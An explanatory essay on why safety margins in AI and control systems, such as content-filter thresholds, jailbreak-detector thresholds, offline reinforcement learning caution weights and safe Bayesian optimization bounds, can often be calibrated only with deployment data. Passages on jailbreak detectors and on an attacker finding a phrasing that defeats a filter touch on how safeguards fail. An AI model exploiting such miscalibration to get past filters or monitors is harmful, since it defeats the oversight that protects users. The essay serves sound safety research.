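# Safety margins that can only be calibrated with deployment data

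## Safety margins and the numbers that set them

A safety margin is the distance people keep between what a system may do and the point where they expect harm to begin. Engineers have long worked with such margins. Nuclear regulators, for instance, set a reactor's operating limits below the conditions in which they think its fuel would fail, because nobody knows exactly where damage starts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) gives that uncertainty as the reason for having margins at all. Reactor specialists writing for the OECD have conceded that "safety margin is a fuzzy term", though they agree it means a distance of some sort.

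Many methods for keeping AI systems safe contain a margin too, and a number called the conservatism parameter sets its width. This parameter may be a threshold, a penalty weight or an assumed bound on how quickly things can go wrong. Its right value often depends on facts about the real environment that become known only after the system starts operating there, when the margin should already be in place.

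A content filter is a simple example. A language model drafts an answer to a user's request. Before the user sees the draft, a second program scores its danger from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. OpenAI's Moderation API is one such filter. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm and flags each one yes or no, using a threshold that OpenAI does not disclose.

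Suppose that answers scoring 0.9 or more usually turn out to be harmful. A threshold of 0.9 then leaves no margin, and any harmful answer that the filter slightly underrates will get through. A threshold of 0.8 leaves a margin of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 a margin of 0.4. The threshold is the conservatism parameter here, and a lower one is more cautious. (The score has to vary for any of this to work. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter that put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1, so that an operator had practically no room to adjust it.)

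*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two rules for picking the threshold for the filters it examines, both worked out on the same 200 texts, half of them harmful. One picks the threshold that best balances catching harmful texts and sparing harmless ones. The other sets a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful text received. This threshold covers only the harmful texts already collected, and a new one may score lower.

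A system is in deployment when its actions have real effects, whether or not the public has access. For example, a chatbot used only by a company's own staff is in deployment if they act on its answers. Researchers who test a chatbot on stored prompts and discard the answers are not deploying it.

### The tolerance and the threshold

Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable before anyone can set the threshold well. Suppose this limit, called the risk tolerance, is one harmful answer reaching a user in every 1,000 requests. People have to choose the figure because no measurement could show that it is correct, and sensible people may choose differently. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and does not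 prescribe a level.

The threshold is a different kind of number from the tolerance. Whether a threshold of 0.8 keeps harm within a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is a matter of fact that depends on who actually uses the system. Calibration means using data to choose the conservatism parameter so that the actual risk meets the tolerance. (Researchers also use the word for a separate property, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mismatch between the two numbers from the user's side. The user wants to specify an outcome, such as a level of risk, but the algorithm requires an instruction, such as a penalty weight. Without a principled way to translate one into the other, the user has to learn the mapping by trial and error.

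Two services with the same tolerance for harmful answers can need quite different filter thresholds. In an invented example, both use the same filter, but the model drafts 10 harmful answers per 1,000 requests at a homework service and 50 per 1,000 at an open chatbot that people enjoy provoking. If a share *p* of all drafts is harmful and the filter misses a share *m* of those, harmful answers reach users at the rate *p* × *m*. To keep that rate within 1 in 1,000, the filter can miss at most 10% of harmful drafts at the homework service and 2% at the open chatbot.

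| Threshold | Harmful drafts missed | Harmless drafts blocked | Harmful answers delivered per 1,000 requests, homework service | Harmful answers delivered per 1,000 requests, open chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 1% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 5% | 3% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 0.2 | 1 |

The homework service needs a threshold of 0.8 and the open chatbot needs one of 0.5, even though their operators are equally cautious. If the chatbot's operator copies the homework service's setting, five times the tolerated amount of harm gets through. If the homework service copies the chatbot's setting, it blocks about 69 more harmless answers per 1,000 requests to stop fewer than one additional harmful answer.

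Whether a threshold carries over from one set of cases to another depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and future cases together would not change their joint probability, as with cards in a well-shuffled deck. If it holds, future cases do not differ systematically from calibration cases, so error rates on the calibration cases are a fair guide to error rates on future ones.

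Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used for calibration and those seen in deployment. The two services differ in how many requests lead to harmful drafts. Shift can also come from how people phrase requests, which changes the scores. The table excludes this effect because it is based on the assumption that the filter misses the same share of harmful drafts in both services.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how a change in scores affects false alarms in detectors that look inside a language model for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get the model past its own refusals. They wanted a detector to flag no more than 5% of harmless prompts, so they scored 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and set the threshold at the score that 95% of them stayed below. When they applied that threshold to prompts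 that real users had typed to chatbots, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. If the two sets of prompts had been exchangeable, the rate would have exceeded about 9% by chance only one time in twenty. The small sample doesn't explain the increase, since equally small samples of real-user prompts gave thresholds with fewer false alarms.

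Recalibrating on real-user prompts brought MTK's false alarms back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama-2, however, the average share of attacks caught across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier success had come from a threshold that flagged far too many ordinary users. The experiment concerned false alarms rather than missed harm, but a threshold set from a collection of harmful examples can be miscalibrated in the same way.

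### Data that arrive too late

The repair needed prompts from real users, which the operator of a new service does not yet have. Calibration is therefore circular, because the filter needs a threshold when the first user logs on, but the data for setting it comes from the deployment that the safety margin is meant to protect. A pre-deployment guarantee, meaning a statement about risk in deployment that someone can justify before deployment begins, has to rely on assumptions or on data from somewhere else. Prinster and colleagues point out that both have problems. Collecting data from unsafe behaviour may be unacceptable, and assumptions are only as good as the practitioner's understanding of the setting, which tends to be poorest where new methods are most promising.

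The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The size of the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and people getting round the safeguards. Companies can only estimate these before release.

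The circularity differs from ordinary hyperparameter tuning because a bad trial of a safety threshold in deployment sends harmful answers to people. Most machine-learning methods have settings that somebody must pick, such as the size of the steps a model takes in training. People usually try several values and keep the best, and the bad trials waste computing time. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), on learning how a physical system responds to its controls without driving it into danger, makes the same distinction. Hyperparameters are usually chosen using validation data, but those that govern safe exploration need values beforehand because they determine how safe the data collection itself will be.

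An operator can test thresholds on stored prompts without putting anyone at risk, but these tests don't show whether future prompts will resemble the stored ones. Expert judgement often fills this gap. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), an expert checks which settings the method predicts to be safe after a single trial at a safe starting point, and adjusts the method's parameters if the prediction seems too optimistic or too conservative.

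The trade-off between safety and usefulness is a separate matter again, because it would remain even if the operator knew everything about the users. A lower threshold blocks more harmless answers, and somebody has to decide how many of those one prevented harm is worth. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared language models as content moderators and scored them with a formula that keeps the two matters apart:

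cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. If 5% of content is harmful and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B has a lower weighted error than Qwen2.5-32B on Hu's error rates, 0.12 against 0.18. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items but seldom flags harmless ones. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B has the lower weighted error, 0.22 against 0.36. λ is a value judgement, which data about users can't settle. The circularity concerns quantities like π, which are facts about the deployment. An operator who guesses π wrongly may pick the wrong moderator by the operator's own standards.

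### What a guarantee can promise

Even a well-founded safety guarantee may cover less than it seems to. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways of stating a safety requirement for systems that learn from reward. For most purposes, these fall into three kinds of guarantee about violations, which are actions or outcomes that cross the declared limit.

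A guarantee can hold on every step, so that no answer crosses the limit. It can hold with high probability, so that the chance of even one violation in a whole run stays below a small figure such as 1%. Or it can hold on average, so that the expected rate of violations stays below the tolerance while individual violations still occur. The filter's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is an average. Prinster and colleagues also control an average risk, using conformal methods, which set a parameter from the ranking of past cases.

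A filter could guarantee safety on every step by blocking everything, but for a useful filter to do so, the operator would have to know for certain which answers can do harm. High-probability guarantees are therefore common where machines learn by cautious experiment, and they leave some chance of failure. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) recommends adding physical interlocks and emergency shutdown conditions to its own method for that reason. The stated probability also depends on the method's assumptions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) found that implementations of one popular family of algorithms had replaced a bound that the theory requires with rules of thumb, and so had lost the guarantee.

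An average and a high-probability limit can rank two systems differently. Suppose two filters each handle 1,000 requests a day for 1,000 days. One lets through a single harmful answer every day. The other lets through none for 999 days, but on the last day an attacker finds a phrasing that defeats it, and all 1,000 answers are harmful. Both average 1 harmful answer in 1,000, but the chance that a given day contains a violation is 100% for the first filter and 0.1% for the second. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point for robots that limiting the probability of any collision during a run is not equivalent to limiting the expected total of a safety cost.

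A limit on the expected number of violations can sometimes serve as a limit on the probability of at least one. Wachi and colleagues relate the two using the fact that this probability is never larger than the expected number. An operator who keeps the expected number per day below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any violation that day below 1%. The inequality is no help for a filter that lets through an average of one harmful answer a day, because the upper limit it gives is 100%.

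Which guarantee is good enough depends on how much harm one violation can do. If a harmful answer is an insult or poor advice, controlling an average is reasonable, since the damage adds up slowly and the operator can correct course. If one answer could help somebody release a pathogen, 999 harmless answers don't make up for it. If violations are independent and occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of having none is about 37% over 1,000 requests and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. Keeping the chance of any violation in a million requests below 1% would require a rate of around 1 in 100 million. The operator of a filter for such dangerous answers cannot wait for a violation to show that the threshold was too high, because that violation would itself be catastrophic.

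## The argument that a margin cannot be set in advance

Four premises make up the case that nobody can set a useful safety margin, with a guarantee, before deployment:

1. The guarantee needs a numerical value for some property of the deployment environment, such as how quickly a safe situation can turn harmful.
2. The evidence available before deployment does not bound that value.
3. People can learn the value only by letting the system act in the environment, and they need a margin before they can do that.
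4. Choosing an extremely cautious value doesn't help, because the system then does nothing useful and its operators learn nothing.

If all four claims hold, a pre-deployment guarantee for a useful system is impossible. In practice they rarely all hold completely, and most safety methods work by making one of them false. The claim about evidence is the least obvious, but a small example can prove its core.

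### Two worlds with the same test results

Suppose x is a setting of a machine, such as its speed, and f(x) measures how far the machine is from doing harm. Safety requires f(x) to be at least 0. The engineers have run all their tests at settings between 0 and 1, and f was 1 every time. They now want to run the machine at 1.5.

In world A, f falls with slope 1 beyond x = 1, so f(1.5) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the machine is safe. In world B, it falls with slope 10, so f(1.5) = 1 − 5 = −4, which is a violation. The two worlds are identical between 0 and 1, so no set of tests in that range can distinguish them. Any rule that turns those test results into a speed limit must therefore give the same limit in both worlds. A limit of 1.5 is unsafe in world B. A limit of 1.1, where f reaches 0 in world B, is safe in both, but in world A it excludes nine tenths of the usable range between 1 and 2.

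Assigning probabilities to the two worlds doesn't solve this problem. An engineer who gives world B a 10% chance before the tests should still give it 10% afterwards, because the results were equally likely in both worlds. If the engineer then said that a margin of 1.5 is safe with 90% probability, that figure would only be their initial opinion.

The engineers lack a bound on the slope. If they knew that the slope was at most L, the conservatism parameter, they could guarantee safety up to x = 1 + 1/L. An L of 2 allows a speed of 1.5, an L of 10 allows 1.1, and an L of 100 allows 1.01. With no bound, the only limit that is safe in every possible world is 1, where the tests stopped. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots that learn by trial and error. It describes safety without prior knowledge as "generally ill-posed",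 since nobody can certify any policy (a rule for choosing actions) as safe without assumptions about how the environment responds.

### Ways to resist the argument

The proof above applies to every rule that starts from the test results, including rules that do not use L. A method without L therefore has to assume something else about the machine or give a weaker guarantee. Conformal methods, for example, only rank past cases and need no slope. But in their basic form they assume exchangeability, and tests at speeds up to 1 are not exchangeable with operation at 1.5. They can help if the machine will keep running at the speeds that the engineers tested.

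Engineering knowledge is a better answer where it exists, because it can rule out world B without a test. A vehicle's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so someone who has measured it at low speed can estimate it at a higher speed. Earlier systems can also supply bounds. If the slope never exceeded 3 in twenty similar machines, it probably won't reach 10 in the next. Safe Bayesian optimisation, which looks for good settings by cautious trials, relies on a bound of this kind, and other methods use data from earlier deployments.

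The method of Vignola and colleagues shows that such knowledge has to include both a model of how the robot responds to its controls, which may come from old data or a simulator, and a number B that bounds the model's error. B has to cover the gap between the simulator and reality, so using a simulator replaces the question of how the robot behaves with the question of how wrong the simulator is. The second question can be much easier for a robot arm, but it may be no easier for a chatbot, since there is no equation for what users will try next week.

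Learning in the environment also does not always require a margin for the whole environment. The engineers know that speeds up to 1 are safe, and they can increase the speed in small steps. Suppose they also know that the slope is at most 10 and can measure f exactly. They can then safely try 1.1. In world B they find f = 0 there and stop. In world A they find f = 0.9, so they can safely go 0.09 further. Each step in world A covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 2, and the seventh takes them past 1.5. The SafeOpt algorithm expands a safe region in roughly this way.

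This is probably the best reply to the argument, but it still uses a bound. If the true slope is 20, the first step to 1.1 gives f = −1, and the engineers cause a violation even though they followed the procedure correctly. They can start from a known safe region, but they can't work out from it how long the first step should be.

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) uses small steps without any formal bound. Its algorithm, LION, trains one policy with an adjustable setting, λ. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the one already in use, and at λ = 1 it pursues only the highest predicted reward. The operator starts at 0, raises λ a little at a time, and goes back to the last satisfactory value if performance drops. In the paper's experiments performance mostly changed smoothly with λ, so the effect of a small step was a reasonable guide to the effect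 of a larger one. Going back to the previous setting would be too late where harm comes suddenly or cannot be undone.

The remaining option is to accept what is lost by not acting, which can be quite sensible. If the existing way of doing things is adequate, an operator loses little by keeping it for another year while other people's evidence accumulates. Methods that tie a system to a reference policy rely on this, because a system that falls back on an acceptable policy is still useful at maximum caution. It doesn't improve on that policy, which is how Swazinna and colleagues describe the drawback of being too conservative.

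Some methods stop working when the caution is extreme. The method of Vignola and colleagues must start with at least one policy that is safe in every environment compatible with B. A larger B admits more environments, and eventually no policy may be safe in all of them. A larger B also requires much more computation, because their guarantee depends on checking each policy in a number of sampled environments that grows roughly with exp(B²/2) for a system described by one variable. Raising B from 2 to 4 multiplies that number by about 400. They found that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice, but without the formal guarantee.

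### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning is a well-documented case of the circularity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour the actions that bring the highest reward. Learning by trial and error would be dangerous in driving or medicine, so the offline version trains the program on a fixed log of past interactions. The program takes no action in the environment until training is over.

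The log covers only what earlier policies did. For anything else the program has to extrapolate, and because it looks for the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick actions that it has overestimated. Nearly all offline algorithms therefore contain a number that sets how strongly to discourage unfamiliar actions. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, use a simple form:

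cautious value = μ − ψ × σ

Each action is scored as μ − ψσ, where μ is its estimated value, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and ψ is the conservatism parameter. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar one has 12 with an uncertainty of 4. The unfamiliar action scores higher if ψ is 0.5 (10 to 9.5), but the familiar one scores higher if ψ is 1 (9 to 8). Dropping the penalty is not a good option, because a comparable method that used μ alone failed to learn useful policies on 11 of 18 benchmark tasks. But the right ψ depends on how good the unfamiliar action really is, and the log contains little evidence about that.

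Researchers commonly looked for a good value by training policies with several values and running each one in the environment. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues objected that this "undermines the main aim of offline RL". In *RAMBO-RL* (2022), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes still described limited online tuning as the most common practice among methods that learn a model of the environment. These papers used simulated benchmarks, so nobody came to harm, but an engineer who wanted to repeat the published results on a real machine would have needed the risky trials that offline RL was meant to make unnecessary.

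Rigter and colleagues measured what happens without those trials. Their algorithm, RAMBO, learns a model of the environment from the log and makes it pessimistic by training it towards predictions that are bad for the policy while keeping it accurate on the logged data. A weight λ sets the strength of this pessimism. For each dataset they considered three configurations. In the online version they ran all three in the benchmark environment and reported the best. In the offline version they chose one using a rule of thumb about the size and stability of the value estimates during training.

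| Benchmark | Total score, online tuning | Total score, offline tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (12 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping) | 826.2 | 785.5 | 5% |
| AntMaze (6 datasets of maze navigation) | 67.0 | 37.8 | 44% |

The maze result is less dramatic than it looks, because RAMBO did badly there anyway; a rival algorithm, IQL, scored 378.0. The comparison also slightly favors online tuning, because the online score is the best of three configurations on the same runs used to choose between them, while the offline score comes from fresh runs. But offline tuning had some help from online results too. One of the three configurations had λ = 0, meaning no added pessimism, and Rigter and colleagues included it because they had found that it worked well on some datasets.

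### Why choosing from the log is hard

Instead of running a policy, researchers can estimate from the log how well it would do, which is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest estimators reweight the logged episodes to resemble what the new policy would have done, but their variance can grow exponentially with episode length. More stable estimators, such as fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), train a second model to predict the policy's total reward, and that model has its own settings, such as the size of its neural network. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" situation. Researchers must tune the evaluator before they can use it to tune the training, and they have no environment in which to check the evaluator either.

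Zhang and Jiang avoid this problem by comparing the candidates with one another. Each candidate comes with a value function, a table or network that predicts the total future reward after each action. For each pair of candidates, their method groups together logged situations to which each of the two value functions gives the same value after rounding. Within each group, it averages the reward received plus the value predicted for the next situation, and compares this average with the candidate's original prediction. A candidate's score is its largest mismatch over all pairings, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. It also chooses the amount of rounding by taking the one that gives the smallest mismatch.

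Zhang and Jiang's method worked well on Atari games and similar tasks, sometimes with a twentieth of the data that FQE needed. It removes the number that somebody had to set, as proposed in the objection to the first premise, but depends instead on assumptions about the candidates and the log. The simplest form of the theory assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right and that the log covers every situation and action.

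Paine and colleagues had already found that choosing a policy from the log can work well under some conditions. For each task they trained 256 policies with different settings, ranked them using FQE, and then ran each one for 100 episodes to learn its true value. Two of their three training algorithms encourage a policy to stay close to the logged behaviour, and for those the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was above 0.9 on most tasks. The third algorithm, D4PG, does not encourage this, and its correlation was low on tasks with a simulated humanoid. In the extreme cases, D4PG's policies were the worst, but the value estimates from its own training ranked them as the best.

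This fits the two-worlds example. The log was a good guide to policies that behaved much like the ones that produced it, but it was a poor guide to policies that departed further from them, and unfortunately the conservatism parameter matters most for these.

### Fully offline tuning since 2025

In the several years since these results, researchers have become stricter about what counts as offline. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that earlier work had often used extensive online evaluation without documenting it. They distinguish "zero-shot" use, in which a single policy is deployed straight after training, from settings in which people compare policies in the environment before deployment, switch between them afterwards or continue training there. For comparisons before deployment, they propose reporting how a method's performance changes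 with the number of trial episodes used for tuning.

The researchers trained 20 policies per method with randomly drawn settings, repeatedly took eight of them, and simulated an operator who picks the best after a limited number of noisy trials. More trials did not always help at first. In one task with a hopping robot, some policies had a worse average than their rivals but a better best episode. As the simulated operator tried each policy once, the chance of preferring one of these "distractor policies" rose. So even an operator who can run a few real trials may choose the wrong setting because of a lucky run.

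Jackson and colleagues also found that success in one kind of environment was a poor predictor of success in others. MOPO, MOReL and COMBO all learn a model of the environment, and their creators had evaluated them only on simulated locomotion. On every other type of task, these three ranked sixth or lower out of ten methods and failed to beat simple imitation of the log. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitted settings.

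In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) do the tuning without any trials. They train several models of the environment on the log, then measure how far the average model is from the logged outcomes and how much the models disagree. They choose model settings that make the sum of these two quantities small and keep the two roughly equal, since a large error with little disagreement is a sign of overconfidence. They then train policies with different settings, run each inside the learned models, and keep the one with the highest median predicted reward. One version of the method, SOReL, also predicts how well the final policy will perform. Another, TOReL, tunes existing algorithms, including their caution weights.

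The results are good for a method that never interacts with the environment. On two simulated robots, SOReL's predictions were off by 120 and 70 points on average, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE (the first robot's figures exclude datasets that SOReL's own diagnostics had flagged as problematic). An online tuning method needed between 5,000 and 36,000 more samples from the environment to match TOReL on four tasks, and on a fifth it did not catch up within the trial. TOReL's predicted scores had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the other 10, an operator could not have relied on the ranking in the same way, and would not have known beforehand which tasks those were.

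There is also a theorem behind the method. If R is the largest possible shortfall from the best policy, γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, and I is the expected mismatch between the learned models and the true environment (for the policy that makes it largest), then

shortfall ≤ 2R × √(1 − exp(−I / (1 − γ)))

This bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee in most cases. A shortfall can never exceed R, but with γ = 0.99, a typical choice, the right-hand side exceeds R once I passes about 0.003. More importantly, I refers to the situations that a policy would meet in the true environment, whereas Fellows and colleagues estimate the error from situations in the log. If the log has gaps, the estimate can be small while I is large. They acknowledge that value estimates are unavoidably biased when coverage is limited, and point out that disagreement among the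 models then tends to rise. Disagreement is a useful warning, and on small datasets for one robot their diagnostics correctly indicated that the policy should not be deployed. But disagreement does not bound the error, because models trained on the same log can agree and still be wrong.

The choice of the median also matters for safety. Fellows and colleagues use it partly because a few very pessimistic models cannot drag it down, but in the two-worlds example, a pessimistic model might be the one that describes world B correctly. They note that a lower quantile would be a valid and more conservative choice. However, someone would have to decide how low, and the log can't be used to estimate how often the pessimistic models are right about situations it does not contain.

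*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can remove the difficulty in general, because in the worst case picking the best policy is no easier than measuring how good each one is. The proof uses a reliable selector to measure a policy's value. The selector chooses between the policy and a fixed reward, which is raised if the selector picks the policy and lowered if it picks the reward. After a few rounds, the reward is close to the policy's value. The known limits on measurement therefore apply to selection too. With A possible actions and H steps per episode, a method that must work in every environment needs a number of logged episodes that grows at least as fast as A to the power H − 1, up to logarithmic factors. With 4 actions and 11 steps, that power is about a million.

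The theorem concerns the worst case, and real logs are often less difficult. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested selection methods on two Atari games, using a standard dataset and candidate policies that differed in training time and in the weight given to caution. None of the methods consistently beat picking a policy at random.

The theory does allow efficient selection under extra assumptions. For FQE, the main assumption is that the log covers what every candidate policy would do. Fellows and colleagues satisfied a similar condition in their tests of SOReL by collecting datasets with deliberately broad coverage. But if an operator has run its existing system cautiously, its log will contain few or no examples of the bolder actions that a smaller margin would allow.

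## Smoothness assumptions in safe Bayesian optimization

An operator whose logs contain no bold actions can still search for better settings through careful trials on the real system, one at a time. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to do this when each trial is expensive. A program keeps a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, uses it to pick the next trial, and updates it with the result. Engineers have used the method to tune drones, walking robots and industrial drives. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may well try a setting that crashes the machine. Safe Bayesian optimisation has to avoid such settings throughout the search.

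The best-known safe algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. They proved that, with high probability, a whole run will contain no safety violations. To use the proof, an engineer needs a numerical limit on how abruptly performance can change between settings before running the first trial.

### How SafeOpt works

Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting, x, of a machine's controller. The machine's performance at that setting is f(x), and a trial is a violation if f(x) is below a threshold h. The engineer doesn't know f but can run the machine at a chosen x and measure the result, with some noise. SafeOpt then works in five steps, which Fiedler and colleagues describe in detail:

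1. The engineer supplies a safe set, which contains at least one setting that they already know to be safe.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This model gives an estimate μ(x) of the performance at every setting, tried or untried, and a standard deviation σ(x) for the uncertainty of the estimate. The uncertainty is small near settings that the machine has tried and grows further away. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the performance at two settings should be.
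3. The algorithm calculates a lower bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), and an upper bound, μ(x) + βσ(x), for each setting. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, it keeps that one.
4. The algorithm expands the safe set. From the lower bound at each safe setting, it subtracts L times the distance to a new setting, where L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on the slope of f. If the result is still at least h, the new setting joins the safe set.
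5. The algorithm looks for safe settings that might be the best one, or whose trial might allow the safe set to grow. Among these it picks the most uncertain. The engineer runs that trial, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The safety of a run depends on steps 3 and 4. If the lower bounds are correct and L is large enough, every setting in the safe set really is safe, so the algorithm can safely try any of them next.

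Some popular versions leave out L and accept any setting whose own lower bound reaches the threshold. In these versions, β controls how conservative the algorithm is. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a setting has an estimated performance of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If β is 2, the lower bound is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the algorithm accepts the setting as safe. If β is 10, the lower bound is 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, and the algorithm rejects the setting, even though the measurements are the same. The algorithm accepts this setting only if β is at most 5.

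SafeOpt needs bounds that hold for all settings in all rounds at once, and a β of 2 does not guarantee this. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean, but that figure applies to one setting in one round. It also assumes that f is drawn at random from the model, and the f of the engineer's particular machine may be much rougher than a typical draw.

### The norm bound inside β

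Mathematicians have derived values of β that do support the proof. Fiedler and colleagues use this one:

β = B + (R / √λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ )

Most of these terms are manageable. R is a bound on the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. K is a table of kernel values for every pair of trials so far, and I is the identity matrix. The term ln det(I + K/λ) grows as the trials reveal more about f. δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail anywhere during the run, so it serves as the risk tolerance.

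B, the difficult term, is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the kernel. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the collection of functions that the kernel can generate. The formula adds B directly, so β can never be smaller than B. In the main experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, the noise never exceeded 0.01, and λ and δ were both 0.01. With those values, the terms after B add up to at most about 1 over a run of 20 trials. Their functions had a norm of 10, so B made up at least 90% of β.

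The norm is larger when performance differs sharply between settings that the kernel rates as similar. Suppose performance falls from 1 at one setting to −1 at another. If the kernel gives the two settings a similarity of 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical, the smoothest function through both values has a norm of about 1.5. If the similarity is 0.9, which implies almost the same performance at both settings, the norm is about 4.5.

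The norm therefore limits how fast f can change, much as the slope bound did in the two-worlds example. If two settings have kernel similarity k, their performance can differ by at most the norm times √(2 − 2k). Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use this inequality in place of a separate slope limit. Their method handles many more kinds of noise than SafeOpt, including noise with frequent extreme values and noise that varies with the setting, but it still assumes the engineer knows the norm.

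Engineers don't usually know the norm. It changes with the choice of kernel, even for the same machine. It also depends on the machine's behavior across the whole range of settings, including unsafe ones that nobody intends to use and where the machine may behave erratically. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, one of which treats it as a kind of energy that is high for functions that oscillate rapidly. They found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a numerical upper bound, and they conclude that engineers cannot at present bound the norm reliably from what they know.

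### Ten thousand runs with the wrong bound

Most implementations have avoided the problem by setting β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated artificial functions whose norms they knew exactly.

They first tested the bounds without running SafeOpt. For each of 100 random functions with a norm of 10, they produced 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which the bounds had to hold, which made the test demanding.

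A failed bound causes no harm if the algorithm never visits the place where it fails, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average, which made some settings safe and others unsafe, and gave the algorithm a valid slope limit about 10% higher than necessary. With β set to 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the function with the most violations contained at least one. They then calculated β from the formula, a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt, with δ = 0.01 but a norm of 2.5 instead of the true 10. Violations occurred in 1,338 runs, when a valid bound would have allowed about 100, and in none when they used the true norm.

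The results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, show how much the safer settings reduce performance. Performance is the final result as a share of the best possible gain over the threshold.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
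| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The row for B = 2.5 is the most misleading. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, but the violation rate averaged over all the functions is below the 1% that δ allows, so somebody who tested the algorithm on many different machines might think that the guarantee held. An engineer with one machine has one function, and if it resembles the worst of the hundred, the chance of a violation is 13%.

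A wrong kernel can also lead to safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with the true norm but a kernel whose length scale (the distance over which f is assumed to vary) was four times too long, and violations occurred again.

### Why trial and error can't set B

An engineer who lowered β from a large value until problems appeared would find the limit by causing a safety violation. Fiedler and colleagues stress that SafeOpt is meant for cases where safety must hold from the first trial, so there can be no tuning phase.

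For the same reason, they refuse to compare Real-β-SafeOpt's performance with that of versions with a tuned β. If an engineer found a β that causes few violations by trying others that caused more, those unsafe trials are part of the method, even though its final score does not include them. Results in supposedly offline reinforcement learning similarly left out the online trials used for tuning.

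Tuning is acceptable where a violation does little harm. A robot that falls onto a soft mat loses a few minutes, and an algorithm that learns from crashes will probably find a better gait than one that tries to avoid every crash. Operators who can tolerate a known rate of violations can also correct the bounds as they go, for example with online conformal methods.

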